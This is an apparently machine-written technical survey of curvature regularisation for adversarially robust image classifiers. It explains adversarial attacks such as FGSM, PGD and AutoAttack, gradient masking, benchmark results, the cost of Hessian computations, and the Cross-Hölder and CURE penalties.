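# Curvature regularisation for robust neural networks, its computational cost and its cheaper substitutes

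## What loss curvature is and how robustness is measured

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce its loss, a measure of its error. Curvature regularisation is a family of training methods that also try to keep the loss from bending much when the input or the weights change slightly. Researchers use it to reduce the errors caused by tiny malicious changes to the input, and to improve accuracy on data outside the training set. Curvature is measured by second derivatives, and a network with thousands of inputs and millions of weights has an enormous number of them, so most researchers penalise a quantity that is easier to compute, expecting curvature to fall along with it.

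### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

Much of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes a picture, which is a list x of pixel values, and computes a score called a logit for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. With only two classes, the classifier is right when the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, and wrong when it is above.

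An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the classifier assigns to the wrong class, where δ is a perturbation the attacker chose (notation from Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*). A perturbation budget ε limits the attacker. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common setting, each pixel value may change by at most ε. The customary budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so these budgets allow shifts of up to eight or four brightness levels, which people rarely notice.

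Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Computing it exactly for a large network would take too long, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a stronger attack within the same budget might fool the network on more pictures.

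### Slope and bend

Near a given picture x, calculus offers an approximation to the loss. If r is a small change to the picture, the second-order Taylor expansion is

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr.

Here g is the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each pixel value. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the picture changes. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, H has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Where they are all zero, the loss is a plane, possibly tilted, and the gradient alone predicts the effect of any small change. Large positive eigenvalues mean the loss climbs faster than the gradient predicts.

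A one-dimensional example shows why curvature matters. Suppose two losses both equal 0.2 and have slope 1 at the original input, and let r be the size of the change to that input. One loss is a straight line, 0.2 + r, and reaches the misclassification threshold of 0.69 at r = 0.49. The other has a second derivative of 10, so it follows 0.2 + r + 5r² and reaches the threshold at r = 0.23. The two would seem equally safe if we measured only value and slope, but an attacker needs less than half as large a change when the loss is curved. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this effect with similar curves and derives general bounds from it, which the section on the method discusses further.

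The Hessian at a single point can miss curvature that matters for robustness. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks are piecewise linear, which means their logits are made of flat pieces joined at creases. The Hessian of the logits is exactly zero at almost every point, but an attacker who moves a short distance may cross many creases, where the gradient changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured how much the gradient changes over a small, finite step. Most work on robustness needs curvature in this wider sense, as the change in gradient across the region an attacker can reach.

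### Input curvature and weight curvature

The loss depends on both the picture and the weights, so it has two Hessians. Input curvature is how the loss bends as the picture changes and the weights stay fixed. It matters for adversarial robustness because the attacker changes the picture. Weight curvature, or sharpness, is how the loss bends as the weights change and the data stay fixed. Researchers have tied it mainly to generalisation, meaning accuracy on unseen data. The usual intuition is that the loss surface for new data resembles a slightly displaced copy of the training surface, and that a small displacement raises the loss only slightly at the bottom of a wide, flat valley but can raise it a lot in a narrow ravine.

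Input curvature and weight curvature are not interchangeable, though their mathematics looks similar. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) points out that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that computes its gradient after moving the weights a short way in a direction that increases the loss, solves the same sort of problem as adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the input. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the output unchanged for every image, so input curvature is unchanged too. But the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the shrunken weights grow a hundredfold.

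Some connection is still plausible because the first layer multiplies weights by pixel values, so a change in either can produce the same change in the layer's output. But any claim that flattening the loss in the weights protects against altered pictures has to be tested by attacking the network.

### Attacks, and training against them

The oldest of the standard attacks is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

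x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

If the loss were linear, no attack within the budget could do better than a single step that changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Each pixel value would contribute its maximum, and the loss would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. On a curved loss, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one long step in the initial direction may not find the largest increase. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving any pixel value outside the budget back within it. PGD-20, for example, takes 20 steps.

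The gap between a network's accuracy under the two attacks is thus a rough gauge of curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured it in 2018 on ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 and a budget of 4/255. The ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy against FGSM but only 0.2% against PGD-20, so FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness. After they trained the network on adversarial examples for 20 more passes through the data, it kept 61.0% against FGSM and 56.9% against PGD-20, and the curvature of its loss had dropped sharply. FGSM was now almost as effective as PGD-20, as one would expect when the loss is nearly linear.

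Training on adversarial examples, or adversarial training, remains the standard defence. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, write it in the usual form, as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct class. The inner maximisation looks for the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting picture. FGSM or PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner problem. Gonçalves and colleagues used ten PGD steps, so each update of the weights required ten additional passes forward and backward through the network. That expense is the main reason to want a curvature penalty that could do the same job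 with fewer gradients.

The choice of test still matters after adversarial training. Gonçalves and colleagues attacked their baseline, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It kept 56.96% accuracy against FGSM, 49.12% against PGD-20, 47.51% against PGD-100 and 44.28% against AutoAttack, the usual standard test. PGD-20 therefore overstated the robustness of even this conventional defence by almost five points. Many older papers on curvature report no attack stronger than PGD-20, so their figures should be discounted by at least about that much.

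AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order and counts a picture as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a ratio of differences between logits. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Square, the last attack, uses only the network's outputs and no gradients. It alters square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a wrong prediction.

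### Gradient masking

The last of these attacks is included because a network can defeat the others without being robust. Suppose the loss in the one-dimensional example starts at 0.2 with a slope of only 0.1 but a second derivative of 20. An attacker judging by the slope would expect to need a change of 4.9 to reach the threshold, but 0.22 is enough, slightly less than for the bent loss above. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warn that small gradients can hamper an attack that follows gradients while the network stays vulnerable to small perturbations. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation.

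Gradient masking can arise from a trivial change, such as multiplying all of a network's logits by 100. No prediction changes, so every adversarial example still works. But on confidently classified pictures, the softmax probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to search in. (AutoAttack's ratio of logit differences is unaffected because the factor of 100 cancels.) Masking can also arise from genuine attempts at defence. Gonçalves and colleagues cite k-WTA, a design that keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and zeroes the rest. Later tests found that its apparent robustness was partly due to obscured gradients.

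Methods that penalise gradients or curvature are especially exposed to this problem because they alter the gradients that the attack uses. If PGD succeeds less often after such a penalty, the loss may really rise more slowly in every direction, as intended, or training may have flattened it only in a tiny neighbourhood of each image and left steep rises a little further out. PGD's lower success rate does not distinguish these cases, and neither does close agreement between FGSM and PGD, because both attacks can be following the same useless gradient.

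To tell the cases apart, a tester needs attacks that don't rely on the defended network's gradients. One option is Square, and another is to craft the perturbation on a different network with usable gradients and then apply it to the defended one. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, had to use the second method because his defence contained an abrupt, non-differentiable step, so an ordinary gradient attack would have made it look more secure than it was. He attacked it through several surrogate models, including the undefended classifier underneath. A black-box attack, which has access only to the network's outputs, should never beat a white-box attack, which has access to everything. If it does, the white-box attack probably failed because the gradients were unusable. The testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) automates this kind of check, with a threshold of 0.15 for the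 discrepancy between white-box and black-box results.

To help deal with the problem, *RobustBench*, the main public ranking, accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, use no randomness when they classify, and run no optimisation loop inside the classifier. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who maintain the ranking, argue that defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. The random-noise methods in later sections stay within the rules if they add noise only during training.

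AutoAttack is a good test for the networks that are admitted. Scionis and colleagues compared it with a large pool of attacks on 30 defended networks. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it was more than 98% as effective as the whole pool combined on every network. They object more to the habit of testing at a single budget ε. Some networks lose accuracy faster than others as ε grows, and varying ε moved each of the study's ten ImageNet models at least two places in the ranking.

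### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

The figures below come from Croce and colleagues and cover only models submitted to RobustBench. WideResNets are convolutional networks named by their depth and width multiplier. Swin-L is a large vision transformer. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
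|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PreActResNet-18, single-step adversarial training (2020) | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, highest listed (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
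| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial training (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, highest listed (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Bartoldson and colleagues lead on CIFAR-10 with work they presented in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The best results on ImageNet have risen steeply. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reported 38.61% as a new record.

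MeanSparse, a method that adds sparsifying operators to an already trained network, is a rival for the top spot on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which surveyed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, puts its robust accuracy at 75.28%. But RobustBench ranks models by the best known estimate, which may come from a stronger attack than AutoAttack, and lists the same network at 73.10%. The gap is small, but it shows that AutoAttack too can overestimate the robustness of a defence that alters activations.

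Bunzel's averages reflect typical results better than the records do. Mean robust accuracy is 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models and 46.69% for the 30 ImageNet models. The robust models are also less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

Much of the gap between an older curvature result of, say, 40% on a ResNet-18 and 73.71% comes from model size and training data rather than the method. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained networks of three sizes with 100 million generated images, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with size, from 58.50% for a PreActResNet-18 to 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16. Extra data made an even larger difference a year earlier, when the same group trained a WideResNet-70-16 that reached 65.87% with extra images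 and 57.14% without them.

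## Why an exact curvature penalty is expensive

The direct way to lower input curvature would be to compute the Hessian H of the loss for every training image, reduce it to a single number and add that number to the loss. But H has one entry for every pair of input variables, so its size grows with the square of the number of variables.

| Variables | Number | Entries in the Hessian | Storage at 4 bytes per entry |
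|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 9.4 million | 38 MB |
| Pixel values of a 224-by-224 colour picture | 150,528 | 22.7 billion | 91 GB |
| Weights of a ResNet-50 | about 25.6 million | about 650 trillion | 2.6 million GB |

The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it would be enough, but halving the memory hardly helps. Each picture has its own input Hessian. The full matrices for a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 pictures would need 4.8 GB, which a graphics card can hold, but those for 128 of the larger pictures would need 11.6 terabytes.

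The weights share one Hessian for the whole training set, and each of its columns has one entry per weight. *Position* (2025), a paper on software for such matrices, describes the memory needed to store even a few columns as prohibitive. *FAM* (2023) penalises weight curvature using the Hessian of a single layer, and even there the computing time varied by up to a factor of a thousand depending on the software routine.

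### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

A penalty seldom needs the whole matrix. Often it is enough to know how the gradient changes in one direction v, which is the product Hv, a list no longer than the picture itself. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute this product for about the price of a gradient. He worked with weights, but the algebra is the same for pixels. It starts from the gradient g a short distance r away:

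g(x + rv) = g(x) + r·Hv + terms of order r².

Subtracting g(x) and dividing by r gives a finite difference, [g(x + rv) − g(x)] / r, which needs only two gradients. The CURE penalty uses this version. Pearlmutter objected to the finite difference because of its rounding errors. The step r must be small for the leftover terms to vanish, but then the computer subtracts two nearly identical lists of numbers and loses most of their significant digits.

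The exact method computes the derivative of the gradient with respect to r at r = 0 by differentiating every line of the program that computes the gradient. The calculation below is for a layer with weights W and activation function σ. Here e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output h, and a dot marks a derivative with respect to r. Products with σ′ and σ″ are elementwise.

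| Step | Gradient computation | Derivative along v |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, into the layer | a = Wx | ȧ = Wv |
| Forward, activation | h = σ(a) | ḣ = σ′(a)·ȧ |
| Backward, activation | d = σ′(a)·e | ḋ = σ″(a)·ȧ·e + σ′(a)·ė |
| Backward, to the picture | g = Wᵀd | Hv = Wᵀḋ |

Computing each entry on the right takes about as much work as computing the one beside it, or a small multiple of that, and never requires forming the matrix H. The total work grows linearly with the number of layers, as *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) confirms for networks built as a simple chain.

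A second method, which is easy to program, computes the gradient g, multiplies it by v to get the single number gᵀv, and differentiates that number. For f = x₁²x₂ and v = (1, 0), gᵀv is 2x₁x₂, and its gradient is (2x₂, 2x₁), the first column of the Hessian. This method tends to use more memory because the second backward pass needs the intermediate values from both the forward pass and the first backward pass.

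A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine-learning conference, timed Hessian-vector products on an A100 graphics card for a ResNet-34, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. With the JAX library, one product took two to three times as long as a gradient. With PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers. The benchmark's overall rule of thumb is that a product takes two to four times as long as a gradient and uses two to three times the memory. This is close to the usual theoretical assumption, which *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) gives as about five times as long and at most twice the memory.

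A single Hessian-vector product is practical to compute, but the full Hessian requires many of them because each yields at most one column. The matrix has one column per input value, so one CIFAR-10 image would take 3,072 products and one 224-by-224 colour image would take 150,528.

### Getting one number out of the Hessian

A penalty has to be a single number. The usual candidates are the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of their squares), and the largest absolute eigenvalue.

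Random vectors estimate the first two. Let s be a list of +1s and −1s chosen by independent coin flips. Then

sᵀHs = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢsᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ.

Every sᵢ² is 1, so the first sum is exactly the trace. In the second sum, sᵢsⱼ is +1 as often as −1, so the terms average to zero. Over many draws, sᵀHs therefore averages to the trace, and each draw requires one Hessian-vector product. *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace* (Liu, Yu and Lin, 2023) uses this estimator, the Hutchinson method, to penalise weight curvature. By the same argument applied to H², the squared length of Hs averages to the squared Frobenius norm of H.

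The matrix H with rows (3, 1) and (1, −1) has trace 2 and squared Frobenius norm 12. The draw s = (1, 1) gives Hs = (4, 0), so the trace estimate is 4 and the squared norm estimate is 16. The draw s = (1, −1) gives Hs = (2, 2), and the estimates are 0 and 8. The estimates average to the correct values, but those from either draw alone are well off. The variance of a single trace estimate is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, and an image's Hessian has millions of off-diagonal entries.

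The trace can also understate bending, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. A loss that curves up by 100 in one direction and down by 100 in another has a trace of zero. The squared Frobenius norm avoids this cancellation.

For the largest eigenvalue, Pearlmutter recommends the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by H and rescales it to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the component along the dominant direction most, so the vector gradually turns toward that direction. With the same small matrix and a starting vector of (1, 1), successive multiplications stretch the vector by factors of 2.83, 3.16, 3.22 and 3.23, approaching the true eigenvalue of 3.24. Convergence is slower when the second-largest eigenvalue is close in size to the largest.

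### Differentiating the penalty

The calculations above measure curvature in a fixed network. Training also requires differentiating the penalty with respect to the weights θ. Ordinary training uses first derivatives, ∂ℓ/∂θ. A penalty on the input gradient requires the mixed second derivative ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x, and a penalty on Hv requires a third derivative, ∂³ℓ/∂θ∂x∂x.

Drucker and Le Cun introduced the gradient version in 1992 under the name double backpropagation. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, worked out its rules for many kinds of layer. A penalty on the gradient of the loss involves only one gradient, but a penalty on the gradients of all C outputs separately involves C of them, so double backpropagation takes C times as long. Etmann found savings of up to about a third for some activation functions, including ReLU, but most of the C-fold increase remains.

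The penalty also increases memory use. Backpropagation runs through the network in reverse, so the program must keep each layer's activations from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that layer. With a penalty on Hv, it must also keep the intermediate results from the first backward pass and from computing Hv, because the final backward pass runs through them too.

An exact curvature penalty takes extra memory and time even when the Hessian is tiny. In *A Finite Difference Approximation of Second Order Regularization of Neural-SDFs*, Yin, Plocharski and colleagues (2025) trained small networks that take the three coordinates of a point in space and output its distance from a surface, so the Hessian has only nine entries. Replacing exact second derivatives with finite differences cut the memory for one curvature penalty from 6.09 to 4.30 GB and the time to convergence from 559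 to 363 seconds. For another penalty, it cut memory from 6.06 to 4.03 GB and time from 391 to 331 seconds, but the reconstructed surfaces were clearly less accurate, with the average error rising from 2.65 to 4.10 on the study's scale. Such a small matrix needs hardly any storage, so the extra memory and time in these cases came from the extra round of differentiation.

### Cross-Hölder regularisation

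Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, combined exact products with a search for the worst direction. Their penalty, Cross-Hölder regularisation, comes from a bound on how far an attacker must move. Let f(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, so that the prediction flips when f reaches zero. Any perturbation δ that flips it satisfies

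‖δ‖ₚ ≥ max over R > 0 of min { R, f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖_q + ½R·K_R) }.

The norms p and q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1, and both can be the Euclidean norm. K_R is the largest operator norm of f's Hessian within distance R of the picture. The operator norm is the most the Hessian can stretch a vector of length 1. In the Euclidean case, it equals the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue.

An attacker who stays within R has to bring f down from f(x) to zero. By Hölder's inequality, the slope can contribute at most ‖∇f(x)‖_q times the length of δ, and the curvature can contribute at most ½R·K_R times that length. Dividing f(x) by the sum of these two coefficients gives the bound. For the one-dimensional curved loss from the previous section, where f(x) is 0.49, the slope is 1 and the second derivative is 10, the bound is 0.23, which is exactly where that loss crossed the threshold.

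The penalty is based on the bound's denominator. For each training picture and each wrong class, it adds the norm of the gradient and a multiple of the Hessian's operator norm. But the bound depends on the largest curvature anywhere in the ball, which would be too slow to find, so Mustafa and colleagues use the Hessian at the picture itself and assume that f is roughly quadratic nearby. The trained network therefore lacks the guarantee that motivated the penalty.

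To find the operator norm, the algorithm starts from a random v and takes ten gradient ascent steps on ‖Hv‖, rescaling v after each. In the Euclidean case, this is closely related to the power method. The best direction v* depends on the weights, but Danskin's theorem allows the derivative with respect to the weights to be computed with v* held fixed, without differentiating through the ten steps. This works because, at a maximum, a small shift in v leaves ‖Hv‖ unchanged to first order. Adversarial training relies on the same theorem when it treats the perturbation from PGD as a constant. Strictly, the theorem requires the true maximum, which ten steps from a random start only approximate.

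One Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as backpropagation and runs in linear time, as Mustafa and colleagues stress, but the algorithm uses many of them. In the Euclidean case, the uphill direction for v is H(Hv)/‖Hv‖, which takes two products. With ten classes, nine are wrong, so taking ten steps for each wrong class requires 10 × 9 × 2 = 180 products per batch. Each product takes as much work as two to four gradients, so the total is equivalent to 360 to 720 gradients. The final update needs nine more products and a backward pass through each, which adds the equivalent of perhaps 36 to 72 gradients.

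The total is roughly 400 to 800 gradient computations per batch, compared with one for ordinary training and 11 for adversarial training with ten PGD steps. A careful implementation could reuse the forward pass and the first gradients, which stay the same during the search, but each of the 180 products would still need its own pass forward and backward through the network. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the search alone would take almost 20,000 products.

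The experiments cover only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain 28-by-28 greyscale images of digits and clothes. A full Hessian for one such image takes 2.5 MB, so it would have fitted in memory anyway. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. It was run once on the cross-entropy and once on a margin between logits, and the reported accuracy is the lower of the two. The baselines were adversarial training and Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which is the same penalty without the Hessian term.

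On MNIST, all three defences did about equally well up to a budget of 4.0 (apparently a Euclidean length, so not comparable with 8/255). Beyond that, Cross-Hölder kept the most accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, it beat Cross-Lipschitz but trailed adversarial training up to 4.0. Adding the Hessian term to a gradient penalty therefore seems to help. The evidence that Cross-Hölder beats adversarial training is weaker, because its advantage appears only at budgets above the 3.0 and 4.0 that Mustafa and colleagues used to tune the methods, and every attack in the test used gradients.

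A side experiment by Mustafa and colleagues supports the computationally intensive search for the worst direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used the gradient instead. On an undefended MNIST network, this shortcut usually underestimated the Hessian's norm, most often by about 5 and sometimes by much more.

### The zero Hessian of a ReLU network

Before running any of this, Mustafa and colleagues had to replace ReLU with Swish, a smooth function that multiplies its input by a sigmoid. They also had to replace max-pooling, which has creases like ReLU. The table of derivatives above shows why. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so σ″ is zero except at the crease. The slope of a logit with respect to itself is constant, so ė is zero at the top of the network, and because σ″ is also zero, ḋ is zero in every layer. Hv is therefore zero for every v at almost every picture. On an ordinary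 ReLU network, Cross-Hölder would compute its 180 products and get zero, and the Hessian term would contribute no gradient to the weights.

The cross-entropy loss does have a nonzero Hessian in such a network, because softmax and the logarithm are curved. The standard Gauss–Newton split, which Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, apply to both weights and inputs, separates the two sources:

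H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)·∇²zₖ.

J contains the derivatives of the logits z with respect to the pixels, p contains the class probabilities, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The second term contains the curvature of the logits, which is zero for ReLU networks. The remaining term uses only first derivatives, weighted by how uncertain the prediction is.

The exact Hessian is therefore a poor target. With two classes, the remaining term is p(1 − p) times the squared slopes of the logit gap. At p = 0.99, p(1 − p) is 0.0099. Multiplying all logits by ten, a milder version of the masking trick from the previous section, makes the squared slopes a hundred times larger but cuts p(1 − p) to about 10⁻²⁰. The exact Hessian nearly vanishes, so a network can satisfy the penalty by becoming overconfident rather than robust.

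The exact Hessian also misses the creases. If a function is flat up to 0.1 and then climbs with slope 10, all its derivatives at zero are zero. A finite difference from zero with a step of 0.2 compares a slope of 0 with a slope of 10 and gives a curvature of 50, but a step of 0.05 gives zero. Pearlmutter treated the gap between the finite difference and the exact Hessian-vector product as an error to remove. In a ReLU network, that gap includes the effect of creases within an attacker's reach, so a cruder estimate with a sensible step length can measure robustness better.

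Creases also affect penalties on the gradient. The gradient jumps at a crease, and Etmann showed that this makes the penalised training loss jump too. Etmann also argued that averaging over a batch keeps these jumps from being a serious problem in practice.

### Measured slowdowns

Most published timings of full training runs are for penalties that take less computation than an exact input-curvature penalty. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the trace of the weight Hessian, estimated using one random vector and a random subset of the weights. Training took 1.2 times as long as usual at a sampling rate of 1% and 1.3 times as long at 5%. Clean accuracy rose from 94.00% to 95.37% at the lower rate. Using all the weights and five random vectors raised it to 95.59% but was "much slower".

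The procedure selects layers at the stated rate, then weights within those layers at the same rate. If implemented as described, a 1% rate would select no layer on roughly four updates in five in a network with about twenty layers. It is hard to see how a penalty applied so rarely could account for almost the whole gain in accuracy. The experiment also included no adversarial attack.

A more widely applicable figure is the fourfold slowdown that Mehrpanah and colleagues report for explicit curvature regularisation. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using an A100. Despite its name, the penalty they timed contains no Hessian. It is

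λ·‖∇ₓ log p_y‖²,

the squared length of the input gradient of the correct class's log-probability. Since the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, this is the 1992 double-backpropagation penalty.

The timing is plausible for that penalty. Its derivative with respect to the weights is a mixed second derivative multiplied by a vector, a calculation like a Hessian-vector product, which the ICLR benchmark found takes as long as two to four gradients. A penalty on Hv adds another order of differentiation, so four times the ordinary training time is better read as a lower bound for exact curvature than as an estimate.

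Mehrpanah and colleagues studied attributions, the maps that show which pixels influenced a prediction. These maps are often input gradients, so when curvature is high, a tiny change to the image can change them substantially. On the ResNet-50, the gradient penalty cut the study's measure of this sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.11 and raised accuracy from 77% to 84%. Training with a larger learning rate gave 0.10 and 83% without extra computation.

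Their explanation is that stochastic gradient descent with a large learning rate can settle only where weight curvature is low, and that weight curvature limits input curvature. The link between the two curvatures depends on a ratio between the size of the network's activations and their sensitivity to the input. The argument assumes that this ratio does not fall as the learning rate rises, which Mehrpanah and colleagues checked on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. The study's attacks were designed to change the maps while barely changing the class probabilities, so its results do not measure robust accuracy for either the penalty or the larger learning rate.

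## CURE, a curvature penalty from two gradients

Cross-Hölder regularisation needs hundreds of Hessian-vector products per batch. In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed CURE (curvature regularization), a penalty that needs far less computation. It compares the gradient of the loss at an image with the gradient a short step away. They arrived at it by studying how adversarial training changes the shape of the loss.

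### Adversarial training flattens the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began with the ResNet-18 that became almost as resistant to PGD-20 as to FGSM after adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned another ResNet-18 for 10 passes through SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. For both, they generated the adversarial examples with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. They compared each network before and after fine-tuning, so they could attribute the changes to the adversarial examples more confidently than if they had compared two separate training runs.

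They then computed each network's curvature profile, the eigenvalues of the input Hessian sorted by size and averaged over 100 random test images. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large in the ordinary networks, and these shrank sharply after the adversarial fine-tuning. The class boundaries also became flatter and moved further from the images.

This finding is compatible with an influential earlier explanation, that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, despite a slight tension between the two. A steep linear loss is already easy to attack, and an upward bend makes it easier still, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

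### How curvature limits robustness

Theorem 1 of the study makes that last point precise for a two-class classifier whose loss is quadratic near the picture. Let c be the loss gap, meaning how far the loss must rise before the classifier makes a mistake. Let g be the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (assumed not to be negative) and u the corresponding eigenvector, with length 1. The shortest perturbation r* that closes the gap, measured by Euclidean length, satisfies

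(‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1).

A perturbation of length α raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α from the slope and ½να² from the bend. Setting the sum equal to c and solving for α gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, suppose the attacker moves a distance α along u or −u, whichever initially raises the loss. The loss then rises by |gᵀu|α + ½να², and the shortest successful perturbation can be no longer than the α at which this increase reaches c.

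With a loss gap of 1, the lower bound gives these distances:

| Curvature ν | Gradient norm 1 | Gradient norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

(At ν = 0 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is c/‖g‖.)

Halving the gradient doubles the safe distance when the loss is linear, but at a curvature of 8 it only increases the distance from 0.39 to 0.44. An ordinary network with a sharply curved loss therefore has more to gain from lower curvature than from a smaller gradient. Once the loss is nearly linear, though, almost all further improvement has to come from the gradient or the loss gap, neither of which CURE targets directly.

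The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images as the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and u. It averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, while two random directions in this space would typically give about 0.02. At a curvature of 8 and a gradient norm of 1, an alignment of 0.43 gives an upper bound of 0.45, not far above the lower bound of 0.39, and an alignment of 0.90 gives an upper bound of 0.40.

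These bounds are tight for the quadratic approximation, but a real loss may depart from it well before the attacker reaches the boundary. The theorem is a good reason to try flattening the loss, but only experiments on trained networks can show whether flattening works.

### Deriving the penalty

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to make every eigenvalue small, so they began with the sum of the squared eigenvalues, the squared Frobenius norm. As with the random-sign estimator in the previous section, the average over random vectors z, here drawn from a normal distribution, gives

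Σᵢ λᵢ² = E‖Hz‖² ≈ (1/h²)·E‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

The right-hand side replaces the Hessian-vector product with a finite difference of step h. An accurate estimate still needs many random directions, most of which would contribute little. If one eigenvalue λ dominates, a random unit vector z has a cosine of about 0.02 with the corresponding eigenvector, so Hz has a length of only about 0.02λ. A direction with a cosine of 0.43 gives a length of about 0.43λ, more than twenty times as much.

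They therefore dropped the average and used a single direction, the sign of the gradient rescaled to length 1:

z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖.

The training objective becomes

ℓ(x) + γ·‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where the weight γ absorbs the factor 1/h².

The alignment figures are for the gradient, and its sign points in a somewhat different direction. The cosine between the two is about 0.8 if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues preferred the sign because an ℓ∞ attacker moves every pixel value by the same amount, but they report almost identical results with the plain gradient. A lower alignment before fine-tuning fits Mustafa and colleagues' finding that the gradient direction usually underestimates the Hessian's norm in an undefended network.

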